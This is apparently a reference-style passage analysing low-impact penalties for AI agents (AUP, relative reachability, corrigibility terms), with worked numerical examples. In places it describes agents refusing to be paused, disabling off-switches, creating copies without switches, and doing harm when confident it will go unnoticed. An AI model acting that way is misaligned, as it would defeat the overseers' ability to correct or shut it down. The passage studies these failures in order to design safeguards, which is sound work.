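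The scale causes a problem in the opposite direction, because it penalizes gradual gains less than sudden ones. If a single action multiplies everything the agent can achieve by 1,024, the scaled penalty is 1,023. If the agent instead takes ten opportunities that each double what it can achieve, each adds a scaled penalty of 1, for a total of only 10, although the agent ends up equally powerful.

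The version in *Towards a New Impact Measure* avoids this discount. It divides each action's penalty by the penalty for a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and always uses the smallest reference value calculated so far, so the divisor can't grow as the agent becomes more powerful. But it is also stricter about useful gains, including the repaired arm.

### A separate term for the off-switch

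Designers could protect the off-switch directly instead of relying on a general penalty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes this approach to building a corrigible agent, meaning one that people can correct or shut down. The agent's reward has five terms, in order of priority:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch usable
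3. telling the truth
4. having little impact
5. completing the task

Gaps between the weights are meant to keep task reward from outweighing the safety terms.

The fourth term is based on AUP but works differently. For k auxiliary functions, the penalty is

(1/k) × Σᵢ |E[uᵢ] before − E[uᵢ] after|

Each uᵢ gives a state a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the states the agent considers possible. One function could be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike attainable utility, the formula has no maximum over policies. It measures changes in chosen facts about the world, so it is closer to a world-state measure than to AUP's measure of power. It can still register a gain in power if a designer includes a function for it. For example, the value of a function for whether the agent has the network password would change as soon as the agent opened the text file, even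 though the file had always been available.

A separate term for the switch is also useful because the low-impact penalty is an average. If the switch is one of 30 auxiliary functions and the agent disables it, that function adds only 1/30 to the penalty. The separate term penalizes the same change by 1 and has higher priority. But because it uses an absolute difference, it would penalize repairing a broken switch as much as disabling a working one.

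Nayebi proves that the agent preserves the switch in a single-round game, where it can disable the switch and act, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. The first term, which rewards deference to people, favors waiting and penalizes the other two moves, and this is enough to make the agent wait. Waiting never disables the switch, so neither the switch term nor the low-impact term has to prevent the agent from disabling it, and the proof needs no separate condition on the switch term's weight.

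Limiting an agent's effect on people's power is no substitute for such a rule either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes an agent that is designed to increase human power but may sometimes refuse to be paused if continuing would increase total human power.

For longer tasks, Nayebi adds two rules that cover the other gains in power. First, the agent may not take an action that is expected to reduce human control more than doing nothing would. A designer sets how much each kind of action reduces control, and could give obtaining network access a high value even though it changes no files. Second, any copy or other agent that the agent creates must follow the same rules. Without this second rule, an agent could leave its own switch alone and run a copy that has no switch.

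The guarantee for longer tasks is weaker. Its proof requires the benefit of behaving safely now to exceed the largest possible loss of later reward. Nayebi acknowledges that raising the weight on deference can't meet this condition when the discount factor is 1/2 or higher, and suggests limiting later rewards more tightly. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the bound on later losses is 498 times the largest reward the agent could receive in one round, while the benefit of behaving safely in that round is less than twice that reward.

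## Irreversible changes that harm nobody

An agent can also change the world permanently without taking away anything that anyone wants. If a penalty treats such changes as serious, fewer settings of its weight will both allow useful work and prevent real damage.

Turner used two examples of this kind to argue against relative reachability (RR). In one, a person chooses whether a huge shell of stars that nobody could ever reach turns by 180 degrees or the planet is ruined except for what the person needs to survive. After the rotation, the person can't reach any of the states they could otherwise have reached, because all those states have the stars in their old positions. RR therefore gives the rotation the highest possible penalty. Attainable utility (AU) ranks the ruined planet as worse, since the person could never have done anything with the stars.

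Turner then gave a more realistic version. A person in a room can have part of the wall painted yellow, but only now, and they know no way to remove the paint within any period that matters to them. They can also wreck their surroundings at any time. Turner argued that the painting is the bigger event under RR, while the destruction is bigger under AU, as most people would judge it to be.

### A theory about people and a method for agents

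Both examples concern AU theory, which judges an event by a person's true values. Designers can't write those values down, so the AUP method uses auxiliary reward functions and the agent's own abilities instead. After talking with Turner, Rohin Shah pointed out that many of Turner's claims were about the theory, not the method, and that RR has no comparable theory behind it.

The theory and the method can give different results. For example, AUP heavily penalizes an agent for connecting to the internet, though people may not find this impactful. Turner replied that AUP measures impact on the agent, and internet access does matter to the agent.

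The examples therefore don't show that AUP would handle the wall correctly. Under AU theory, the effect on a person depends on their values, so painting the wall doesn't harm someone who doesn't care about its colour. AUP isn't given those values, and if its auxiliary goals are random, some will favour white walls. We would have to calculate whether AUP still ranks the two events correctly.

### The wall in numbers

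The numbers in this example are this reference's own. The assumptions are:

- The wall has 2 possible colours, white and yellow, and is white now.
- The surroundings have 100 possible arrangements, and 10 of them are ruined. This makes 2 × 100 = 200 states.
- The agent can paint the wall only now. After this step, the colour never changes.
- The agent can ruin the surroundings at any time but can never restore them.
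- Otherwise, the agent can move freely between arrangements, stay in any of them, and is so patient that travel time doesn't matter.

If the agent does nothing, it can reach all 100 states with a white wall, including the 10 ruined ones. If it paints, it can reach the 100 states with a yellow wall. If it ruins the surroundings, it can reach only the 10 ruined states with a white wall.

Undiscounted RR counts the states that the agent could have reached by doing nothing and now can't:

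painting: 100/200 = 0.50

ruin: 90/200 = 0.45

For AU, each auxiliary goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The best of n states is then worth n/(n + 1) on average, so ruin lowers attainable utility by

100/101 − 10/11 = 0.990 − 0.909 = 0.081

Painting replaces 100 states with 100 different ones. The average over all goals stays at 100/101, but for each separate goal the best yellow state is usually slightly better or worse than the best white one. The gap between two numbers is twice the higher one minus their sum. The higher of the two best rewards is the best of all 200 states, which is worth 200/201 on average, so the average gap is

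2 × 200/201 − 2 × 100/101 = 1.9900 − 1.9802 = 0.010

These figures use the summary function that each method normally uses. The table adds the alternatives.

| Measure | Changes counted | Painting | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | losses | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| RR | gains and losses | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| AU, random goals | losses | 0.005 | 0.081 |
| AU, random goals | gains and losses | 0.010 | 0.081 |

The calculation supports Turner's ranking, even with goals that contain no information about people. Suppose that painting would add 1 to the task reward, and so would ruining the room. An RR penalty on losses stops the agent from ruining the room only if the weight is above 2.2, but any weight above 2 already stops it from painting. With the standard AU penalty, before division by the scale, any weight between about 12.3 and 101.5 lets the agent paint but stops it from ruining the room.

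RR's result depends heavily on Turner's condition that the agent can paint only now. If the agent could paint the wall yellow at any time, even after ruining the room, then doing nothing would keep all 200 states within reach. Painting would still put the 100 white states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.50. But ruining the room would put 180 states out of reach instead of 90, for a penalty of 0.90, and RR would rank the two actions correctly. Under Turner's condition, the yellow states don't count in the comparison because the agent loses them by doing nothing.

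Giving more weight to the states people value doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each intact state has a weight of 10 and each ruined state a weight of 1, whatever the colour of the wall, for a total of 1,820. Painting puts white states with a combined weight of 910 out of reach, and ruin puts states with a combined weight of 900 out of reach, so painting still has the higher penalty. Intact rooms count for more under these weights, but the formula doesn't treat an intact yellow room as a replacement for an intact white one.

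### Describing the room by its features

According to Shah, AUP has an advantage with painted walls because reward functions tend to concern particular aspects of a state. RR could gain the same advantage through *featurization*, which means describing a state by separate features, such as the wall's colour and the arrangement of the surroundings, instead of as a whole.

RR would then measure how well the agent can bring about each value of each feature. Victoria Krakovna has described a similar extension that measures the reachability of sets of states. "White wall" is the set of all 100 states in which the wall is white, and the agent can reach the set if it can reach any one of those states.

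The example has 2 colours and 100 arrangements, so there are 102 feature values. Painting the wall yellow makes one of them unreachable, the colour white. Every arrangement stays available, because the agent can rearrange the room as easily with a yellow wall as with a white one. Ruin makes 90 arrangements unreachable for the agent but doesn't change which colours it can reach.

painting: 1/102 = 0.01

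ruin: 90/102 = 0.88

The penalties for the two actions differ by a factor of 90 under this version of RR and by a factor of about 8 under AU with random goals. Counting gains as well would double the penalty for painting and leave the penalty for ruin unchanged. Shah's reply therefore succeeds in this example, and a designer could get the ranking Turner wanted without replacing reachability with reward.

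But someone has to choose the features and decide how much each of them counts. If the designer averages within each feature before averaging across features, the colour of the wall counts as much as the whole of the surroundings. Painting removes 1 of 2 colours and ruin removes 90 of 100 arrangements, so the penalties become

painting: (1/2 + 0)/2 = 0.25

ruin: (0 + 90/100)/2 = 0.45

The ranking is still correct, but the factor has fallen from 90 to 1.8. Krakovna and colleagues criticized two other methods for relying on state features, which they said kept those methods from being general in their present form. RR over features would have the same limitation.

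### Air molecules and other irrelevant details

Krakovna raised a related objection to AUP. She expected that, in the real world, a penalty that uses no information about human preferences would depend mostly on things people don't care about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. Two rooms that look identical differ in countless such details, so a reward function that gives every exact state its own random reward would mostly reward particular arrangements of air.

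The wall example shows what this does to the penalty. Suppose the air can be in 1,000 patterns, and the agent can produce any of them in any room. There are now 1,000 times as many states, and the AU penalty for ruin falls to

100,000/100,001 − 10,000/10,001 = 0.00009

The agent loses almost nothing because, for almost any random goal, some ruined room has a pattern of air that scores nearly as well as the best intact room. The penalty for painting shrinks by about the same proportion, so AU still gives the right ranking, and a much larger weight could make up for the smaller penalties.

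The ranking can change if the description gives more detail about one kind of outcome than another. The calculation so far used only 10 ruined arrangements of the surroundings, but rubble can lie in a vast number of positions. Suppose the description distinguishes 9,910 ruined arrangements and the same 90 intact ones.

| Measure | Painting | Ruin |
|---|---|---|
| RR, exact states, losses | 0.50 | 0.0045 |
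| AU, random goals, gains and losses | 0.0001 | 0.0000009 |
| RR, all feature values together, losses | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| RR, averaged feature by feature, losses | 0.25 | 0.0045 |

AU now penalizes painting about 110 times as much as ruin. The room and the agent's abilities are the same as before, but the designer now describes the rubble in more detail. AU ranked the actions correctly earlier because the description happened to have few ruined states. Only the version of RR that counts all feature values together still ranks them correctly, and its penalties have also become much smaller.

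Krakovna proposed that the description would stop mattering if it never treated two situations as the same when they differ in *true reward*, meaning what people really want. Many descriptions meet this condition, since adding detail never breaks it. The coarsest of these keeps only the differences that affect the true reward.

Take her example of a vase that might be blue or green. If people care only whether there is a vase in the room, the coarsest description has two states, vase and no vase. A finer description has one state for each colour of vase, plus one for no vase. In the following calculation, which is this reference's own, an agent that could repaint the vase whenever it liked breaks it instead:

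| Description | RR for breaking the vase | AU with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| vase or no vase | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.17 |
| 2 colours or no vase | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25 |
| 10 colours or no vase | 10/11 = 0.91 | 11/12 − 1/2 = 0.42 |

Both penalties depend on how many colours the description includes. Krakovna's solution is to define the goals over the coarsest description that fits the true reward. A goal such as "have a vase in the room" gives the same reward for a blue vase as for a green one, so adding colours to the description doesn't change its value. RR can do the same if it uses the set of all states with a vase. She concluded that AU and this version of RR are independent of the description, but only if their goals or sets come from the coarsest description that fits.

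If the room is described for a person who cares only whether the surroundings are intact, it has two states, intact and ruined. Painting then has a penalty of 0 under both RR and AU, while ruin has a penalty of 0.50 under RR and 0.17 under AU. This is the answer Turner wanted, but to get it, the designer needs to know which differences people care about.

AU theory has a similar requirement. In his notes to *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner wrote that any way of dividing up the world will do as long as it can represent what the person cares about, which excludes treating everything as a single state. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, suggested how people arrive at these divisions. A person who can't get to the moon has no reason to distinguish money on the moon from money near Alpha Centauri. Both count as "unreachable money", so moving money from one to the other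 has little impact.

Another commenter thought a capable agent would solve the problem by itself. The commenter expected its internal model to leave out distant stars and displaced air, which don't affect its goal, and to represent people in detail because they do. But designers can't rely on the agent's goal here. An agent that represented only what its task requires would leave out many of the things the penalty should protect.

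Restricting what the agent can perceive has a similar drawback. If the agent can't detect individual air molecules, their positions don't affect the penalty. But as Krakovna noted, people care about some things that are hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room.

### Rewards for observations and for staying on

Turner replied that Krakovna's objection misunderstood AUP. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he had defined auxiliary goals over the agent's history of actions and observations. In grid worlds, the agent sees the whole state, so rewards for observations are also rewards for states. He said the penalty depends on the state of the world in the sense that a calculator's output does, but a calculator's computation isn't about the solar system it is in.

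He gave the example of goals that reward the agent for the colours it sees, summed over time. The wall would hardly affect a goal that favours blue and disfavours yellow, because the agent could look somewhere else. With the grid-world discount factor of 0.996, an agent that needs two steps to turn away from the yellow wall, and earns nothing during them, loses only about 0.8 percent of its discounted reward.

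This explains, without reference to air molecules or human values, why the penalty for paint is small. It doesn't guarantee a large penalty for destruction, though. If a blue object remains somewhere in the rubble, the agent can look at that too, and the loss is again roughly the time it takes to turn around. Turner expected real destruction to reduce the agent's ability to bring about many different observations, so the argument depends on the agent losing power. That may not happen when the damage is to somebody else.

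Using observations doesn't remove the need for a description either. A camera can produce far more images than a grid world has states, and a goal that assigns each image an unrelated random number would be as uninformative as one over molecules. Turner's colour goals avoid this because they assign similar values to similar images. Another participant in the discussion suspected that if AUP worked at all, it would be because some of its goals reconstruct a sensible picture of the world from the observations and reward that.

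Turner also asked about using survival as the only auxiliary goal, as in Turner and colleagues' off-switch example. Krakovna agreed that her objection doesn't apply to that goal, which isn't random and doesn't involve air. Turner suspected that the choice of auxiliary goals matters little for advanced agents, because power is useful for nearly any goal and survival is a direct measure of power.

A survival goal gives the right penalty for the harmless changes in his thought experiments, but may not for the ruined planet. Rotating the stars or painting the wall doesn't affect whether the agent stays on, so the penalty is 0. But he specified that the ruined planet still provides what is needed to survive. If this includes the agent's power supply, the agent can collect as much survival reward after the ruin as before, and the penalty is again 0. The survival goal leaves out nearly every detail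 of the world, including those that distinguish ruining the planet from the harmless changes.

### A bucket of water

The dispute continued over an example in Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019). A robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about the quantity of water, the robot can undo the spill by refilling the bucket. If they care about the salts, undoing it takes a lot of work, and if they care about the exact molecules, nobody can undo it.

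Armstrong described a robot and three buckets. One bucket holds ordinary water, another holds water carefully balanced for an industrial process, and the third holds water from the last bath of the owner's late husband. The robot does physically almost the same thing to each bucket, but the harm is very different. An agent that avoided every irreversible change that matters to some possible goal would do nothing, because nearly every action causes such a change.

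Turner answered that AUP has little to do with literal reversibility, and that kicking the bucket would change attainable utility for most goals anyway, so the robot would walk around it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes AUP as encouraging "conservative, reversible behavior". This is only roughly right, partly because the permanent paint in the wall example has a very small penalty when AUP uses random goals.

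Another commenter, Michael Cohen, thought AUP could distinguish some of the buckets without information about human preferences. If a goal requires a certain mixture, losing that mixture sets the agent back by about the time it takes to make it again. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996, the total discounted reward is 250. Losing a mixture that takes one step to replace reduces this total by about 1, and losing one that takes fifty steps reduces it by about 45. Losing a mixture with many uses would also affect more goals. This argument works for the industrial water, whose value comes from what someone can do with it, but not for the bathwater, which is useless for almost every purpose and valuable to one person.

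Krakovna considered the discussion of molecules a distraction. She understood Armstrong's point to be that a measure without any information about human preferences can't distinguish a bucket with sentimental value from an ordinary one. The coarsest description that fits the true reward would distinguish them, but a designer who doesn't know that reward can't be sure of having such a description. Armstrong called this an excellent summary.

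She suggested two ways to provide the missing information. The weight on the whole penalty can reflect how important the task is, so a robot sent to put out a fire at the far end of the pool would kick almost any bucket. Weights on particular states or auxiliary goals can reflect how valuable the bucket's contents are. Designers might infer these weights from how people have arranged their surroundings, without asking anyone. Armstrong agreed, and thought low-impact methods need some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree that an action has little impact.

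In her 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure independent of human preferences probably couldn't be useful, and credited Shah with the point. A designer can build preferences into the description of states, the weights, or both. The wall example suggests that the description matters more for RR, since adding weights to exact states still left painting with the higher penalty. Krakovna was unsure whether a measure that includes preferences would be easier to build than an agent that learns human values in general, but she thought a separate penalty would at least make the agent's goals easier to interpret.

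An imperfect set of preferences may be enough here. Matthew Barnett, commenting on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, argued that an agent maximizing a slightly wrong goal could cause a catastrophe, while slightly wrong auxiliary goals might not, because the agent uses them only to measure its impact.

### When every action is irreversible

Krakovna also considered a chaotic world, in which every action, including doing nothing, leads to states that no other action could have led to. The real world is probably like this at the level of molecules. If an agent sits down, the air moves differently, and no later action will put every molecule where it would have been.

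RR over exact states fails in such a world. Suppose that doing nothing leads to 100 reachable states, 90 intact and 10 ruined. Sitting down leads to another 100, also 90 intact and 10 ruined, and ruining the surroundings leads to 10 others. None of these 210 states can be reached after more than one of the three actions. The figures, again this reference's own, are:

| Measure | Sitting down | Ruin |
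|---|---|---|
| RR, exact states, losses | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| AU, random goals over exact states | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| RR, intact or ruined | 0 | 0.50 |
| AU, random goals over intact or ruined | 0 | 0.17 |

After either action, the agent can no longer reach any of the 100 states that follow from doing nothing, so RR over exact states can't distinguish the two. AU over exact states can, but only because the ruined branch has fewer states. If ruin led to 100 states of rubble, its AU penalty would be 0.010, the same as the other action's.

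"Preserving options" can therefore still mean keeping *kinds* of states available, such as rooms with a whole vase in them, but no longer particular states. Krakovna pointed out that breaking a vase makes a goal that rewards vases harder to achieve, even if the exact states differ in every branch. She expected chaos to cause no further trouble once designers had auxiliary goals that aren't dominated by irrelevant details. The same is true of RR if it uses sets of states.

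Large unpredictable effects are harder to treat this way. Taking a different route to work may eventually change who is born, and that matters. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked what distinguishes a butterfly whose wingbeats change next year's weather from an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested a rule based on what the agent can predict. An ordinary movement is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. But if the agent worked out how to cause a hurricane by twitching its elbow, Hobson's rule would forbid the twitch.

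A penalty on expected attainable utility works similarly. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 250 if a city survives and 50 if a hurricane hits it, and the chance of a hurricane is 1 percent whether or not the agent moves. The expected value is 0.99 × 250 + 0.01 × 50 = 248 in both cases, so moving has no penalty. If the agent knows that a particular movement will cause the hurricane, the value after that movement is 50, and the penalty is 198.

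This depends on the agent using everything it knows when it calculates the penalty. Krakovna warned that exempting butterfly effects might encourage the agent to cause harm through them. The easiest remedy she saw was to limit how well the agent can model the effects of its actions, which would also make the agent less useful.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, which has some of these properties. SafeLife is a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread, and no cell next to the agent can come to life or die, so an agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The worlds have billions of states. The agent's tasks involve creating grey cells or removing red ones, and its side effects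 are the differences between how the green cells develop and how they would have developed without it.

Random goals over observations of this size would have taken far too long to learn. The researchers instead let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to summarize each observation as a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward. For comparison, they tried a random projection, which reduces the observation to one number without learning anything about its structure.

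The learned summary reduced side effects in all four tasks. Compared with an agent trained by the same method without a penalty, the AUP agent had 28 percent of the side effects in one task and about 75 percent in another. In the task where new cells appeared at random, it had 39 percent of the side effects and earned 11 percent more reward. The random projection halved side effects in that task but had little effect on them in the others.

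Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, but earned less reward. When new cells constantly appeared, it wandered around and usually earned no reward. It failed because it used a crude comparison with the starting state, so this result is little evidence about RR with a better baseline. Turner and colleagues didn't run an RR agent, and they noted that RR is hard to calculate in large worlds. We can't tell from their results whether reachability or reward is the better quantity to track, but the results do show that the same own-power penalty can work well or badly depending on how it summarizes what the agent sees.

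## Harm that leaves the agent's power unchanged

A permanent change can do serious harm without affecting what the agent can do. If a delivery robot runs over and kills a dog, the owner's loss is permanent, but the robot's motor, battery and network connection still work, and it can carry out nearly every task it could before.

### The dog in numbers

The following calculation is this reference's own. It assumes that:

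- The dog is alive or dead, and everything else in the yard has 100 possible arrangements. This makes 200 states.
- The agent can kill the dog at any time but can never revive it.
- Otherwise, the agent can move freely between arrangements, stay in any of them, and is so patient that travel time doesn't matter.

If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all 200 states. If it kills the dog, it can reach only the 100 states with a dead dog. The penalties are

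RR, undiscounted: 100/200 = 0.50

AU, random goals: 200/201 − 100/101 = 0.005

Counting gains as well as losses makes no difference, because the dog's death makes nothing easier to achieve. The AU penalty was much larger for ruining the room in the wall example because that left the agent with few arrangements to choose from. The dog's death leaves it with all 100 arrangements, and the best of them is usually almost as good for a random goal as the best of the original 200.

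A penalty this small may not stop the agent from killing the dog. With AUP's default weight of 0.67, killing it lowers the agent's reward by about 0.0033. If the task is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.996, arriving one step later lowers the discounted reward by 0.004, so the agent would run over the dog to save a single step.

RR's penalty is a hundred times larger, but RR gives the same penalty for harmless changes. Suppose that instead of killing a dog, the agent can permanently scratch the underside of a garden table. The underside is either scratched or unscratched, and everything else again has 100 arrangements, so the penalties are still 0.50 and 0.005. Describing the yard by its features doesn't distinguish the death from the scratch either, since each removes one feature value out of 102.

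### Adding information about the dog

The designer has to tell the agent that the dog matters more than the table. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, and AUP lets the designer choose the auxiliary goals. To compare these remedies, suppose the yard contains both the dog and the table, so there are 2 × 2 × 100 = 400 states.

| Measure | Killing the dog | Scratching the table |
|---|---|---|
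| RR, all states weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RR, states with a living dog weighted 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| AU, 30 random goals | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| AU, 29 random goals and one for a living dog | 0.036 | 0.0024 |

Weighting exact states in RR helps only a little. However much weight the designer gives to states with a living dog, the penalty for killing it can't exceed 1, while the penalty for the scratch stays at 0.50. The added AU goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the dog is alive, makes the penalty for the death about 15 times the penalty for the scratch. RR could separate the death from the scratch as clearly if the designer put the extra weight on the feature "dog alive" instead of on whole states.

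Turner and colleagues suggest a way to obtain relevant goals without listing every side effect. A designer could train an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with factory equipment. When the agent later gets a more ambitious task, it would calculate its penalty using what it learned about those three goals, so it would avoid breaking vases, making messes or damaging the equipment. But harm to a dog in the factory would affect the penalty only if it changed the agent's ability to handle vases, clean or make widgets.

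### Exchanging one thing for another

In the earlier example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that replaces a diner's sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase may keep as many options as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can bring about eight outcomes with the sushi if it leaves the dish alone. If it swaps the sushi for the vase, which it can do only now, it can bring about eight different outcomes with the vase.

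| Measure | Penalty for the exchange |
|---|---|
| Change in empowerment | 0 |
| Change in average attainable utility | 0 |
| AU goal by goal, losses only | 0.05 |
| AU goal by goal, gains and losses | 0.10 |
| RR, losses only | 0.50 |
| RR, gains and losses | 1.00 |

Empowerment stays at 3 bits and average attainable utility at 8/9, so a penalty on the agent's total power does not penalize the exchange. AUP's usual penalty does, because it adds up the size of the change for each goal.

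The goal-by-goal penalty still doesn't measure the harm to the diner. If the belt had carried a vase that nobody wanted and the agent had replaced it with lunch, every number in the table would be the same. The AU penalty also shrinks as the number of outcomes grows, from 0.10 with eight outcomes on each side to 0.01 with 100.

### Harm that the agent can reverse

Suppose an agent locks a person in a storeroom because they keep walking across its path, and lets them out when it has finished its work. Undiscounted RR, counting only losses, does not penalize this. The agent has the key, so it can still reach every state in which the person is free.

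Discounting adds a small penalty. If unlocking the door takes two steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability of a state with the person outside falls from 1 to 0.98. If the person is outside in half of the states, the average loss is about 0.01. This loss measures how much the locked door would delay the agent, and it would be the same if the room held a chair instead of a person.

The penalty may also not depend on how long the person stays locked in. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the agent only when it locks the door, so an hour and a year of confinement add the same amount. Opening the door would add another small penalty, because states with the person inside would then be two steps away. With the inaction baseline, the agent would receive the penalty at every step until it released the person, so it would have a reason to do so.

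If the description of the state included the person's memory, the harm would be irreversible, because the agent could never return to a state in which the person had not been locked in. Even undiscounted RR would then give a penalty. But it would also penalize a harmless conversation with the agent, because the person would remember that too. Unless the designer gave some memories more weight than others, the penalty would depend on how many states each memory ruled out, not on how bad the experience was.

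### Ruining what only others need

Large-scale destruction usually uses up resources the agent could have used. In his 2018 post, TurnTrout argued that turning the planet into paperclips has a high impact partly because the agent would never get the energy back. An agent that depends on farms, power stations and intact roads would lose many of its abilities by destroying them.

But an agent that runs on sunlight and needs neither air nor water could poison the planet without losing much of its own power. Suppose the surroundings have 100 habitable arrangements and 100 poisoned ones, and the agent can poison them at any time. Poisoning the planet then leaves 100 of 200 states within reach, just as killing the dog did. RR gives a penalty of 0.50, and AU with random goals gives 0.005. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, the AU penalty is 0.

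AUP uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, so it penalizes the disaster only to the extent that the agent needs the same things people do.

### Why both measures pass the test with a person

The published experiments seem to contradict these calculations. In Turner and colleagues' Damage world, a person paces between the agent and its goal, and contact with the agent removes the person from the grid. The agent without a penalty walked straight to the goal and bumped into the person. The RR agent and every version of AUP, even those that failed other tests, reached the goal without touching the person.

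The penalties work in this world because a state consists mainly of the agent's position and the person's position. Once the person is gone, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes them, and RR counts all of those states as losses. Each random auxiliary goal gives a separate reward to each combination of positions, so removing the person changes what the agent can achieve for almost every goal. Some goals become harder to pursue, which explains why the version of AUP that counts only losses also passed.

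The dog calculation shows how much a small world helps AUP. The rows differ only in the number of arrangements of everything other than the dog. The last column gives AU's penalty divided by the scale and multiplied by AUP's default weight.

| Other arrangements | RR | Loss in AU | Reduction in AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0049 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

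With 10 other arrangements, the AUP agent would accept a detour of up to seven steps to spare the dog, but with 100 it wouldn't accept even a one-step detour. The designer could raise the weight, but that would also increase the penalties for everything else that changes the agent's abilities. The RR agent would spare the dog in all three yards, and would go just as far out of its way to avoid scratching the table.

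In the Beware of Dog experiment from TurnTrout's 2018 post, the agent has to reach its goal without running over a dog. The AUP agent succeeded when it could plan with a simulator. It waited until near the end of its plan to cross the dog's path, because stopping halfway before then would have added to the penalty. A simpler version based on Q-learning couldn't compare the results of waiting for more than one step, which TurnTrout described as a limitation.

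In that experiment, however, each auxiliary goal rewarded the agent for a single arrangement of the board, instead of being random. This makes attainable utility almost the same as reachability. With goals like these, the agent in the dog calculation would completely lose the ability to achieve half of its goals, so its average loss would be 0.50 instead of 0.005. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about AUP with random goals. The Damage test did use random goals, but only in a very small world.

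### When people react to the harm

Outside a gridworld, harming someone can affect the agent's power because people respond. If the dog's owner finds out what the robot did and switches it off, the robot can no longer achieve anything. If the dog's death raises the chance of a shutdown by 10 percentage points, average attainable utility falls by about 10 percent, twenty times the loss from the death alone.

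Turner expected this effect to make AUP agents careful. If people promised not to shut the agent down before a set date unless it behaved badly, it would have a strong incentive to avoid anything they might disapprove of. He called this an approval incentive and hoped it would give the agent a limited awareness of what people value.

But the penalty then depends on whether anyone finds out. Turner acknowledged that an agent might still do small, bad things if it were practically sure that nobody would notice. An agent that expected to hide the dog's body would again face a penalty of only about 0.005. The incentive to avoid harm is also weak when the victims have no influence over the agent, as with wild animals or people in another country.

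### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's main defence of own-power penalties is that they don't have to prevent every kind of harm. In his later review of the 2018 post, he wrote that an agent seems to have a reason to hurt people only if doing so helps it achieve its goals, unless it has an "evil" goal that rewards harm directly. A general version of this claim, which he calls the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, is that badly specified goals tend to make catastrophic plans optimal because those goals reward gaining power.

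The case for a power penalty can be set out in four premises:

1. If the best plan for a badly specified goal is catastrophic, this is because the plan gains power for the agent.
2. An agent that has nothing to gain from power therefore has no reason to cause a catastrophe.
3. A penalty on measured power takes away what the agent would gain.
4. People can tolerate or repair harm that falls short of a catastrophe.

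Turner gave the conjecture a 70 percent chance of being true. If it is true, he thought an idealized penalty that measures power correctly had an 85 percent chance of preventing catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply about a 60 percent chance that the conjecture is true and such a penalty would prevent catastrophe. The conjecture doesn't require preventing ordinary side effects, but he also gave a 65 percent chance that some version of AUP would solve the side-effect problem for a very wide range of real tasks, provided the agents were less capable than people.

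### Is power always the reason?

Turner supports the first premise with two further claims. One is that as long as people keep control over the future, their long-term prospects remain fairly good. With time, energy and resources, they can create new things they value, and one bad event rarely ruins everything after it. The other is that an agent would realistically take control from people only to gain power for itself.

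The first of these claims is plausible for humanity as a whole, but it hardly applies to individual victims. The dog's owner may still have money, health and many years to live, but none of this brings the dog back. Turner's claim is about catastrophes, so the dog isn't a counterexample, but it shows how much harm the defence leaves out.

Turner also suggested that most human catastrophes are "objective", meaning that they reduce the abilities of many kinds of agents. An asteroid strike, for example, would be bad for people, fish and machines. A commenter replied that a powerful agent could avoid such events and still have a reason to remove people from power, which would be a catastrophe for people but not for the agent. Turner answered that he was proposing to penalize the agent's gains in power, including any from taking over from people, not to have it avoid objective catastrophes. This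 answers the objection about a takeover, but a machine could still poison the planet as a by-product without gaining power.

The claim that agents have a reason to seek power also relies on disputed mathematics. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to many recent theorems on power-seeking and applies them to two formal models, one by Turner and other researchers. Turner has noted that his theorems cover only optimal policies in worlds the agent can observe completely, which isn't realistic, though he still finds them informative. If the theorems fail for real agents, those agents may be less dangerous than Turner feared, but a larger share of the remaining danger would come from harm that a power penalty doesn't address.

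### Harm by carelessness

An agent can cause harm without being motivated to. Turner gives the example of an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. He accepts that such cases exist, and claims only that when catastrophic plans are optimal, the incentive to pursue them usually comes from the benefits of power.

A reader of Turner's work objected that an agent could do something terrible, such as killing a person, without becoming more powerful. The reader then withdrew the objection because AUP also penalizes losses of power and so would keep the agent from blowing up the Earth. Turner asked why the agent would want to kill someone, if not to gain power. He thought a penalty on gains alone should be enough.

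The Damage experiment suggests an answer to his question. The agent without a penalty bumped into the person because they were in its way. It wasn't trying to harm them and gained no power by doing so. The vase on the shortest path breaks for the same reason. An agent with a large enough task could do much greater damage this way, for example by choosing a slightly cheaper industrial process that contaminates a region's drinking water.

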